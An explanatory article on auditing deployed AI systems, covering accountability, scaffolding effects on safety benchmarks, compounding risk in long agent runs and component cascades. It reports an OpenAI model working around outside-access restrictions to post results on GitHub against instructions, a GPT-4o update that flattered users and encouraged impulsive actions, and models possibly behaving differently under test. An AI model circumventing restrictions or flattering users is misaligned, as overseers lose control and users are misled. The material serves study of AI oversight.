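# Auditing deployed AI systems and assigning responsibility for what they do

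## What an audit of a deployed AI system is

In an audit of a deployed AI system, an auditor gathers evidence about what the system does in real use, compares that evidence with stated criteria and reaches a verdict that someone has to answer to. Most of these systems contain a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. The system also includes the parts that engineers build around the model to shape its behaviour, which are called scaffolding (prompts that carry standing instructions, memory, document retrieval, tools and the interface). The permissions the model holds and the people who use and supervise it are part of the system too.

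Auditing became more pressing once AI systems moved from writing text to taking actions. In an AI agent, the model chooses and carries out steps by itself, such as deleting a file, making a payment or sending a message. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical office example in which an agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

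The complaint raises three hard questions: what happened, whether the system broke a rule, and who is responsible. The disclosed detail may have come from the customer's record, from the outside service's reply, or from something the agent had kept in memory after an earlier task. The company may have a rule against sending personal data to strangers but no rule about a customer's own accountant. There may also be several pieces of software from different suppliers between the employee who wanted the email sent and the service that supplied the data. Nian and colleagues claim that for most deployed agents nobody could answer these questions with confidence, because the logs tend to leave out retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Their survey is based on security findings in six open-source projects, and they concede that companies may keep internal records that public code does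 not reveal.

### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model or system a set of inputs, scores the outputs and reports the result, usually before release. It often measures a single alignment property, which is a trait the makers intend the model to have, such as truthfulness or refusal of harmful requests. For example, the developer of the model inside the email agent may have given it a thousand requests for private data and counted the refusals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes this kind of offline testing before deployment as the dominant way of assessing machine-learning systems.

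Monitoring is continuous observation of a system that is already running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places it in the stage of a system's life where an agent performs tasks in its live environment while people observe, assess and correct what it does. The paper also notes that, under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, such monitoring is a condition of compliance for high-risk systems. In the office, monitoring might be a filter that flags every outgoing email containing an account number. The flags are evidence, but somebody still has to decide which of the flagged emails broke which rule.

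The purpose of an audit is to make that decision. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, use a definition from the engineering body IEEE: an independent evaluation of whether software, and the process of making it, conforms to the applicable regulations, standards and plans. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, emphasize evidence, which the auditor systematically obtains and evaluates before communicating the result to stakeholders. People also use the word far more loosely. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, warns that without a shared meaning, nobody can verify a company's claim that its system has been audited.

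An audit's findings can depend heavily on the criterion it applies, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. COMPAS is a tool used in American criminal courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared its false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had marked as high risk, and found that the rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, both claims hold when checked with an auditing tool called AVOIR, each under its own specification of fairness. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were applying different rules. The email agent could give rise to a similar disagreement. Its email was a breach if the rule forbids sending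 any personal data outside the company, but may not have been if the rule forbids sending only what the recipient had no right to see.

### Accountability and auditability

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a relation between someone who acts and a forum that can demand information about the actions, discuss the answer and impose a sanction. His example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let twenty-five elected barons put complaints to the king of England and enforce redress. In Kun's view, a forum that cannot sanction anyone provides no accountability. Raji and colleagues add that the organisations that design and deploy an algorithm can be held accountable, but the algorithm itself cannot, because it is neither a moral nor a legal agent.

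Nian and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly, to mean that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for any violation. The email agent would meet that standard once somebody had traced the leak to, for instance, a missing approval step. It would not yet meet Kun's standard, which requires a manager, a regulator or a court to hear the explanation and to have some power over the company. The customer has an interest in both, so it is sensible to define accountability as requiring that people can determine compliance and that someone must answer for a breach.

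A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. (Nian and colleagues break auditability into five conditions, which concern the quality of the records.) Auditability is easily confused with transparency and explainability. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) reserve "transparency" for the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and "explainability" for making its decisions understandable to people. The office could publish every prompt the email agent runs on and still have no log of which customer record it opened on the day of the leak. A model may also leave an excellent log even if nobody can explain its reasoning. Nian and colleagues observe that even a perfectly aligned model is unauditable inside a system that keeps poor records.

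They go further and hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Their definition makes this nearly a truism. It is less certain under Kun's definition, because he allows a forum to punish a party for refusing to supply information, and a regulator could treat missing logs the same way. The company would then be punished for its bad records, but the customer would still not learn how the information got out.

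### Who shapes the system, and what they can see

The developer trains the model. The integrator builds a product on it, and the deployer, in this case the office, puts that product to use. Users give the system its tasks. The system also affects people who never use it, such as the recipient of the email or the customer whose record the agent opened. A single company can hold several of these roles. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government digest of public comments, notes that a deployer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on their own data) becomes a developer too.

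These parties act at different points in what may be called the alignment lifecycle, the stages at which people shape or check the system's behaviour. Authors divide it differently; a 2022 draft from NIST, the US standards institute, has seven stages, from planning and data collection to the impact of use. The following division is convenient for questions about behaviour and uses the email agent as the example.

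| Stage | Who shapes behaviour | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The developer writes down how the model should behave; the integrator and the deployer add rules for the product | Their own intentions. The developer has probably never heard of this office |
| Training | The developer chooses the data and decides which behaviour to reward | The data, the intermediate versions of the model and its behaviour along the way |
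| Testing | The developer tests the model; the integrator may test the product | Scores under test conditions |
| Integration | The integrator writes the prompts, connects the customer records and the outside service, and decides whether an email needs approval | Its own code, and the model's outputs |
| Operation | The deployer grants permissions and appoints supervisors; users give the agent tasks | The deployer sees whatever logs the product keeps; a user sees the request, the result and perhaps the draft |
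| Update | The developer replaces the model, the integrator edits a prompt, the outside service alters its replies | Each party sees its own change and may miss the others |
| Retirement | The deployer switches the system off and decides which records to keep | The surviving logs and stored memory |

Nobody in the table has a full view of the system. The people most likely to know why the model behaves as it does are far from the office, and the office knows little about how the model was trained. The public comments that NTIA collected disagreed about who should be accountable. Some wanted it to be developers, who make the critical early decisions and have knowledge nobody else has. Others, including the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on operators, who make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects society. NTIA says that responsibility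 should depend on each party's role and that information has to go both ways, with developers telling deployers what uses they intended and deployers reporting back on refinements and actual effects. It leaves the exact division of responsibility to be worked out elsewhere.

In the email case, the recipient raised the alarm, even though people outside the system see the least of it. The recipient had no access to logs or prompts and knew only what had arrived in the inbox. An office with no working way to receive such complaints might never have learned of the leak.

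### Autonomy and social embedding

Two features of a deployed system affect the size of these gaps in knowledge. The first is autonomy, which depends on how many steps the system takes between human approvals and what those steps can alter. An agent that looks up a record, drafts a reply and waits for an employee to press "send" has little autonomy. The same agent has much more if it handles a whole day's correspondence alone and emails strangers, since nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it.

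Each approval also means that someone can later tell an auditor what the draft looked like, though that person's account may be unreliable. Vadlamani and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine proposes, among the things an auditor of human–AI interaction should examine. An employee who approves two hundred drafts in a morning has probably read few of them.

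The other feature is social embedding, the system's dependence on the people and institutions around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) includes the user population, task domain and oversight structure in deployment context. Changing any of these can change the harm the same software does. A misdirected email from a shoe shop is a nuisance, but one from a clinic may reveal a diagnosis. Older fields of safety work reached a similar view long ago. Mökander's review of them reports that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling mistakes rather than broken components. Raji and colleagues use the comparison of a power plant that runs reliably for years but pollutes the whole time, and so would pass an inspection that checked only its electricity output.

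### From housing tests to agents

The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and its modern commercial sense owes much to a British act of 1844 that required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Algorithm auditing also has roots in social science. In a housing audit, two testers who differ only in a trait such as race apply to the same landlord, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them. Mökander dates such studies to the 1950s, while *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits economists at the US housing department in the 1970s.

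Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing online platforms the way those researchers had audited landlords. Their first example is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Staff noticed that agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged the display so that its own flights came first. In 1984 a US regulator ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. An algorithm's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code, and expert programmers had publicly disagreed about what a published part of Reddit's ranking code did. So they described four alternatives to reading the code: surveying users, sending automated queries, running fake accounts, and recruiting people to act as testers. They thought recruited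 testers were the most promising, partly because American computer-misuse law made the automated methods risky. They also expected companies to fight back, because a platform audit targets one company, whereas a housing study estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered individually.

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that a company's own employees audit its AI products before launch. They argued that outside auditors usually arrive after the harm and can examine only a model's outputs, because firms guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. In their scheme, a team of employees scopes the product's purpose and risks, maps the people and components involved, collects the documents, tests the system and reflects on the results. The audit can end in a decision to abandon the product. They demonstrated the process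 on imaginary clients, one of which wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Internal auditors have more access, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, in part because companies rarely publish the findings. Auditors who finish before launch can also at best predict what an agent will send to a real customer.

The assumption that one firm builds one product does not hold for language models, because one company trains the model and many others adapt it. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues therefore called for audits at three levels, covering the provider's governance, the model before its release, and each application built on it, with the findings at each level informing the others. They described the division of responsibility between provider and downstream developer as unresolved.

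When the system is an agent, the audit examines a particular action on a particular day. Nian and colleagues have tested several of the necessary mechanisms separately, using tools they built themselves, but have not yet completed an audit of one deployed system from evidence to verdict. Other recent proposals also cover the developer as an organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out graded levels of assurance for third-party assessment of leading AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators inside access to examine training runs and models in use, as well as the final version before release, because some worrying behaviour may appear only in circumstances that did not arise in training. Both concentrate on the companies that build the most capable models, so the office with the email agent would still need somebody to examine its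 own prompts, permissions and staff.

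## Why good scores on single properties do not show how a deployed system will behave

The model inside the email agent could refuse all thousand of its developer's test requests for private data and still take part in a leak. An employee might ask for a routine reply to a customer, and the agent might open the customer's record, as it should, but then include a line from it in the draft. The test doesn't cover this case because its requests ask for private data directly. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues made the general argument that nobody can infer from tests of a model alone how well the deployed system behaves.

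### One model, two medical systems

The argument begins with the claim that the behaviour of a deployed system depends on the model, the scaffolding and the context:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the deployed behaviour, M is the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), S is the scaffolding, and C is the deployment context (users, task and oversight). The f means only that B depends on M, S and C. Nobody knows the form of f, and the paper does not try to estimate it.

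The next premise is that a test of the model gives the same score whatever product someone builds around it. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two systems that give clinical advice using the same model. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. Deployment B has a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Asked about a drug interaction, A answers the question as it stands, whereas B points out what information is missing and waits for it. Both run on the same weights, so testing the model alone cannot show which behaviour a patient will get.

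Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same available data. Deployed behaviour is non-identifiable from the model's score unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference. The final premise is that neither condition usually holds in real use. For example, the office with the email agent can rewrite the prompt, switch on memory or drop the approval step without changing the model.

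The logic is sound, but it shows only that the score does not settle how the system will behave. The score could still be a very good guide if different scaffolds and contexts changed behaviour only slightly, and how much they change it is an empirical matter. Strictly speaking, nobody ever tests M alone either. Every test includes a prompt, an answer format and a scoring rule, so a "model score" describes the model in one rather bare scaffold.

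Context is probably the hardest of the three to build into a test, because the right behaviour varies with it. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) observe that leading developers' methods aim at a single set of values for all contexts, deployments and times. They separate general duties, such as not stealing, from rules that hold only in a particular place, such as a company's requirement that a manager approve air tickets before anyone books them. Their main example is a hypothetical counselling system that might favour individual strategies in the United States and family-oriented ones in China. The example generalises broadly about both countries, but the distinction between general duties and local rules matters for the email agent, because no developer can train or test for a rule that only this office has.

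Even for general values, researchers often leave the standard vague. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. When annotators labelled the behaviour each paper was trying to produce, they used "underspecified" most often. Many papers also left it unclear whose judgement of good behaviour should count. The annotators worked from titles and abstracts in a single archive, so some of the full papers may be clearer. Still, a clinic can do little with a harmlessness score if nobody has specified who the system should avoid harming.

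### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a system is aligned should say which of four levels the evidence comes from. The examples in the right-hand column apply their levels to the email agent.

| Level | What someone examines | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What training has put into the model | The developer rewarded the model for protecting private data |
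| Response | Outputs under fixed inputs | The number of refusals among a thousand test requests |
| Interaction | Conduct over several turns, such as clearing up an unclear request or helping a user check the result | Whether the agent asks which of two customers with the same surname the employee means |
| Deployment | The system inside a workflow, with its policies, oversight and organisation | Whether emails to real customers keep to the office's rules, given the approvals that employees actually carry out |

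On this view, evidence at one level is enough to support a claim at that level but not a claim at a higher one. The paper adds that lower-level evidence gives an "upper bound" for higher-level claims. This makes more sense as a limit on how confident anyone should be in those claims. It cannot be a limit on how well a deployed system performs, because deployment B's scaffold makes it do better than the bare model.

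The paper proposes replacing the single score with a short profile in which researchers state the level of their claim, their evidence about the model and about interaction, the scaffolding, the context, and the configurations the evidence covers. They can enter "not measured" where they have no evidence. For example, the developer of the email agent's model could enter its refusal score and write "not measured" for context, so the integrator would know what it still had to test. A company could still claim more than its evidence supports, but the profile would make the mismatch easy to spot.

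### What sixteen benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined sixteen current benchmarks to find out which levels they reach, including TruthfulQA (truthfulness), IFEval (following instructions) and Chatbot Arena (which of two answers people prefer). They call this an audit, although they examined published tests rather than a deployed system.

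Two outside coders read the papers and official documentation and scored each benchmark on eight features of interaction. Three recur in the argument: handling unclear requests, letting the user steer how the model reaches an answer, and helping the user check the answer. The other five are memory across turns, shared understanding, who has to repair mistakes, adaptation to the individual user, and realistic workflow. A benchmark got 0 if it did not measure the feature, 1 if it measured it partially or incidentally, and 2 if it measured it explicitly. In the main set, every score above 0 needed a supporting quotation. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores, a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed least on handling unclear requests, with a kappa of 0.58 in the main set.

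None of the sixteen benchmarks got any credit for measuring whether a system helps users check an answer, for instance by stating its uncertainty or citing a source. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools and talk to customers under a company's policies, got partial credit for measuring user control over the process. Four benchmarks measured interaction in some depth, but each covered a different part of it. Realistic source material did not guarantee a realistic test either. WildBench takes its tasks from over a million real conversations, but it uses a checklist to score a single response to each task.

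The finding about checking answers is slightly weaker than it looks. When coders disagreed in borderline cases, the final score was generally the lower one, which the paper describes as conservative. But the finding is that something is absent, so lower scores favor it. This mattered in one case, where one coder gave the HELM benchmark partial credit for helping users to check answers, the other gave none, and the final score was 0. The paper also takes its eight features largely from research on human–computer interaction, and it acknowledges that a list drawn from another tradition would produce different gaps. Still, it seems safe to conclude that widely used benchmarks do very little to assess whether users can check the answers they get. The paper also reports an experiment that tried to test whether this omission matters in practice.

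### The same scaffold around different models

The experiment held three models fixed (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout) and changed their standing instructions. Each model answered fifteen medical, legal and technical prompts under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 180 transcripts. Twelve prompts left out information that a good answer needed, and the other three were complete and served as a control. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them. The table gives the average score, out of 2, for helping the user check the answer on the twelve incomplete prompts.

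| Standing instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing information first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Claude stated its uncertainty when instructed to, but the same instructions did not change GPT-4o's average score. Llama scored highest with no special instructions, although the differences between its four averages were not statistically significant. An integrator who finds a prompt that works with one model therefore has little reason to assume it will work with another.

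The test is small for such a broad claim. It varied only the system prompt, not the context, memory, tools or permissions, so it can't show what effect those have. Each average rests on twelve transcripts. The coders judged the text of the answers, and no user tried to check anything. The coders also scored all 180 transcripts once, discussed their disagreements, tightened the definitions and scored the same transcripts again. The published agreement figures come from the second round and would probably have been lower on fresh material. The paper's "saturated" label for GPT-4o is also odd, because its score of 0.33 out of 2 is close to the bottom of the scale. In an illustrative conversation outside the blinded test, GPT-4o gets the full 2 with the same kind of scaffold, so its low score may depend on details of the prompts or settings.

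*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a much larger study, gives a better idea of how much scaffolding changes scores. It tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. In one scaffold, the model reasoned in a loop and could call simple tools such as a calculator. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's draft. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate calls of the model and combined the results.

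The loop and the critic each kept pooled scores within two percentage points of the direct answers, while map-reduce lowered them by 7.3 points. Part of the explanation is that splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options, so the model treated it as an open question in the separate calls. When Gringras compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions, measured safety differed by roughly 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks. Some of the apparent change in the model's behaviour may therefore be a change in what the benchmark measures.

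The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8, so the scaffold's average effect would have poorly predicted the change in either model. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The scaffolds were simple, with no access to email or web search, and the models answered questions rather than taking actions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, also built most of the test software, so Gringras asks for an independent replication. The two experiments support a moderate version of Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument. Some scaffolds make little difference on average, but nobody can tell in advance whether a particular model in a particular product will follow the average.

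### Small risks over many steps

Benchmarks mostly score one answer at a time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps in a single task. Suppose that the email agent has a 0.1% chance of disclosing something improper at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes n steps without a breach is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an agent has a one in 1,000 risk of failure at each step, independent of the other steps, its risk of failing at least once is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 5%, the risk per step would have to be about one in 20,000. The difference between these two rates is hard to detect with an ordinary test, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 steps on average would still answer 1,000 test questions without a failure more than a third of the time.

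Real steps are not independent, however. A more general formula avoids the assumption by letting the risk at each step depend on everything that came before it:

chance of no breach = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

Here hₖ is the chance of a breach at step k, given the whole history before that step and no earlier breach. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) analyses risk in a similar way and counts only safety-critical opportunities, the moments when a breach could occur. An agent that spends 990 steps tidying a spreadsheet and ten steps writing to strangers may have only ten such moments.

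History can raise the risk in several ways, one of which is that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Telling a model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. Showing it only the most recent turns helped, but that works only for tasks that do not depend on older information. An agent answering a customer's third email, for example, needs the first two. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect appeared regardless of the model's size and went away when models reasoned before answering. The experiments involved looking up numbers and adding them, so they only suggest that breaking one rule makes a model more likely to break another.

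Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026) that closely resembles the email agent, an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary outside the company. Each step may be acceptable on its own, but together they leak confidential information. Using 357 recorded runs of 40 test tasks, *SafetyDrift* estimates that an agent doing communication work had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps of reaching even a mildly risky state. For technical tasks, the chance stayed below 5% from any state. The paper's model also implies that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from an assumption that risk never falls, so it tells us little about real agents.

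Memory carries history from one task into the next. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that agents with memory broke safety rules more often than agents without it when both processed the same streams of emails. Because the emails also changed over time, the paper presents this result as a check on realism and does not claim that accumulating memories caused the risk to grow.

The 63% can also be too high if, in real work, some tasks are riskier than others. If half of the agent's tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 0.2% risk per step, the average risk per step is still 0.1%, but the chance of a breach in a randomly chosen task of 1,000 steps falls to about 43% because the breaches cluster in the risky tasks.

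Research on whether agents can finish long tasks faces the same difficulty. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. He later abandoned the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the risk seemed to fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the evidence does not settle whether the risk falls. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and only the easy ones remain, so the overall failure rate can fall even while the risk within each task stays constant or rises.

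Zhao's remedy is to run the same task several times. He cites a finding that in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have. The data cover failures to complete a task, and breaches of a rule may follow a different pattern. But an auditor will probably learn less from running one office task a hundred times than from running a hundred different tasks.

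OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that emerged in long runs of one of its models during limited internal use, with no customers involved. In an internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such failures, and the company paused access to the model. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which would make later steps riskier than earlier ones.

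### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case involving ordinary users is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

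The update had done well on most of the checks whose results OpenAI reports. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI also runs safety evaluations before release, aimed mostly at harm by malicious users, but it does not report their results for this update. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

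OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so these ratings probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory of past conversations made the effect worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Before the full withdrawal, the company changed the system prompt to try to quickly reduce much of the harm. It does not report how well this worked, but it evidently expected the same weights to behave better with new instructions, which fits the argument about scaffolding.

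In another respect, the case fits poorly with the argument of Vishwarupe and colleagues, because it shows that evidence from the right level is of little use when it measures the wrong thing. The A/B tests used real people in the real product, so they came much closer to deployment than any benchmark does, but they were still misleading because they measured approval. A fairly simple test for sycophancy at the response level might have caught the problem, and OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process.

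People had also begun to use ChatGPT differently. OpenAI wrote that many were now asking it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a main concern in its safety work. Flattery matters more when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they want help with a spreadsheet. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A rating given right after an answer does not measure how months of agreement affect the user.

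### What model tests are still good for

Tests of single properties are still useful, because some dispositions matter wherever a model is used. A model that readily helps to plan a poisoning, for example, is a worry in any product. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such properties deserve testing, and two of Gringras's scaffolds had small average effects, which suggests that scores sometimes carry over reasonably well. If a model gives away private data in a plain test, an integrator should expect the same in the product unless something in the scaffolding prevents it. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the product may put the model in situations that the test did not contain. The test also does not measure whether the model follows rules that only one office has.

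Another defence of model tests is that they are cheap and comparable, since anyone can put the same questions to every model, while every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers have put comparability ahead of validity, and they suggest testing all models in the same few standard scaffolds. The comparisons are also less reliable than they appear. On Gringras's sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.25 with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is far too uncertain to decide a release. Model tests remain useful for shortlisting models and for noticing when a new version does worse than the old one on the same questions.

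The strongest objection is that people can test whole systems before release. The non-identifiability argument does not rule this out, since it concerns tests of the model alone. The integrator could give the email agent its real prompts, tools and memory, put it in a mock office with invented customers, and count the improper disclosures. Researchers already test agents at scale. Gringras cites Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases on which none of sixteen models scored above 60% for safety. A test of the integrator's own system would fix S and imitate C, and would be much better evidence than the refusal score.

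The mock office would still leave gaps. It has no customers who have dealt with the agent for months, and it may miss cascades, in which each component alters what the next one receives, or later changes in what people ask for. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Companies can fill some of these gaps by monitoring the live system, as many already do. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that the usual measures, such as clicks and completed tasks, show whether the deployer is getting what it wants, not whether users can check what they are told.

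After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI combined the two approaches. It built new tests from those failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reports no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These are OpenAI's own judgements, and it notes that the model did not always attempt the same action again in the replays.

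## Deciding what the audit covers and what counts as a failure

Before anyone can audit the email agent as a whole system, someone has to define that system by listing the parts and people that shape the agent's emails. They also have to set criteria for what the agent must not do. An auditor with no such list might test the model thoroughly and never check the address book that supplied the wrong recipient. Even after finding out exactly what happened, the auditor would have no basis for calling it a breach without the criteria.

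### How effects build up between components

The formula B = f(M, S, C) lists what deployed behaviour depends on, but not how one part affects the next. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls this process a cascade. In a component cascade, each part changes what the next one receives, and the effects accumulate. The paper describes five kinds of transformation a component can make. The right-hand column applies them to the email agent.

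| Transformation | What the component does | In the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | Retrieval gives the model the customer's record |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | The system prompt tells the model to be thorough |
| End-user contextual | Brings in one user's history or settings | Memory supplies the employee's habit of copying in a colleague |
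| Restrictive | Removes or blocks material | A filter strips out account numbers |
| Presentational | Changes the format | A template adds earlier correspondence below the reply |

Each of these choices is sensible, but together they can cause a leak. If the template adds the earlier correspondence after the filter has run, an account number in an old message goes out even though the filter works correctly. Running the filter last would prevent this, so cascades can weaken or cancel a fault as well as make it worse.

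Neumann and Singh's main example is a chatbot that offers employees mental health support. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A company database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A language model then receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply. The remark about momentary stress ends up as a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

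A test of the language model alone would probably find nothing wrong, because the model responded suitably to an input that said there was a crisis. Someone who examined only the finished product would see the report but might not know whether to change the retrieval, the classifier or the rule for filing reports. The example is hypothetical, and the paper does not measure how often cascades cause harm, but it gives auditors a good reason to record what passes between components.

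The stakeholder cascade concerns the parties that control the components. Their instructions often have different ranks, so a platform's rules may override the integrator's prompt, which may override an employee's request. The employee may have asked for the right thing and be unable to see the instruction that changed it. What counts as one component also depends on the party. The office sees the outside service as one component that returns an answer, while the supplier sees a database, a model and perhaps a queue of human reviewers.

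An agent chooses its tools while it works, so the map has to include every tool it could call, even those it did not use on the day of the leak.

### What audits of whole systems examine

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews AI audits that look at connections of this kind. It compares them with audits in aviation, which have covered how components work together since the 1960s. Even so, failures in how components worked together contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The manufacturer had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in handling its errors.

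The reviewers searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58 that examined how parts of an AI system interact with each other, their surroundings or other systems. They coded what each audit assessed.

Forty of the 58 documents assessed technical performance. Only six (10.3%) assessed compatibility, meaning whether the mechanisms connecting the parts work together, such as whether software versions match. Only four (6.9%) assessed oversight, which the review defines as whether decision-making authority is clear and people actually exercise it. These figures are low, given that the reviewers chose the documents because they dealt with integration. The oversight figure may be slightly too low, since 48.3% of the documents assessed accountability, and some of those may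 have considered decision authority under that name.

According to Davis and colleagues, many of the documents also treat a model's scores as if they described the whole system. They cite an audit of AI systems that classify possible melanomas. The audit reported only model-level measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects. A clinic would also need to know whether the photographs reach the model intact and what a doctor does when the model is wrong. The criticism may be a little harsh here, because the audit's title refers to "medical-image classifiers", which fairly describes what it tested.

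The review is a better guide to published research than to what companies do now. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and less than 30% cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. The search also took place almost two years ago and relied mainly on academic databases, so it may have missed audits in industry.

### Duties without an owner

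A map of components can still leave out the people meant to keep them safe. Safety engineers look for such omissions by describing a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, a team or a program) acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. In the office, a manager might suspend the agent after reading complaints about it. The loop fails if no manager has that power, if the complaints never reach the manager, or if the manager decides too late to stop the emails.

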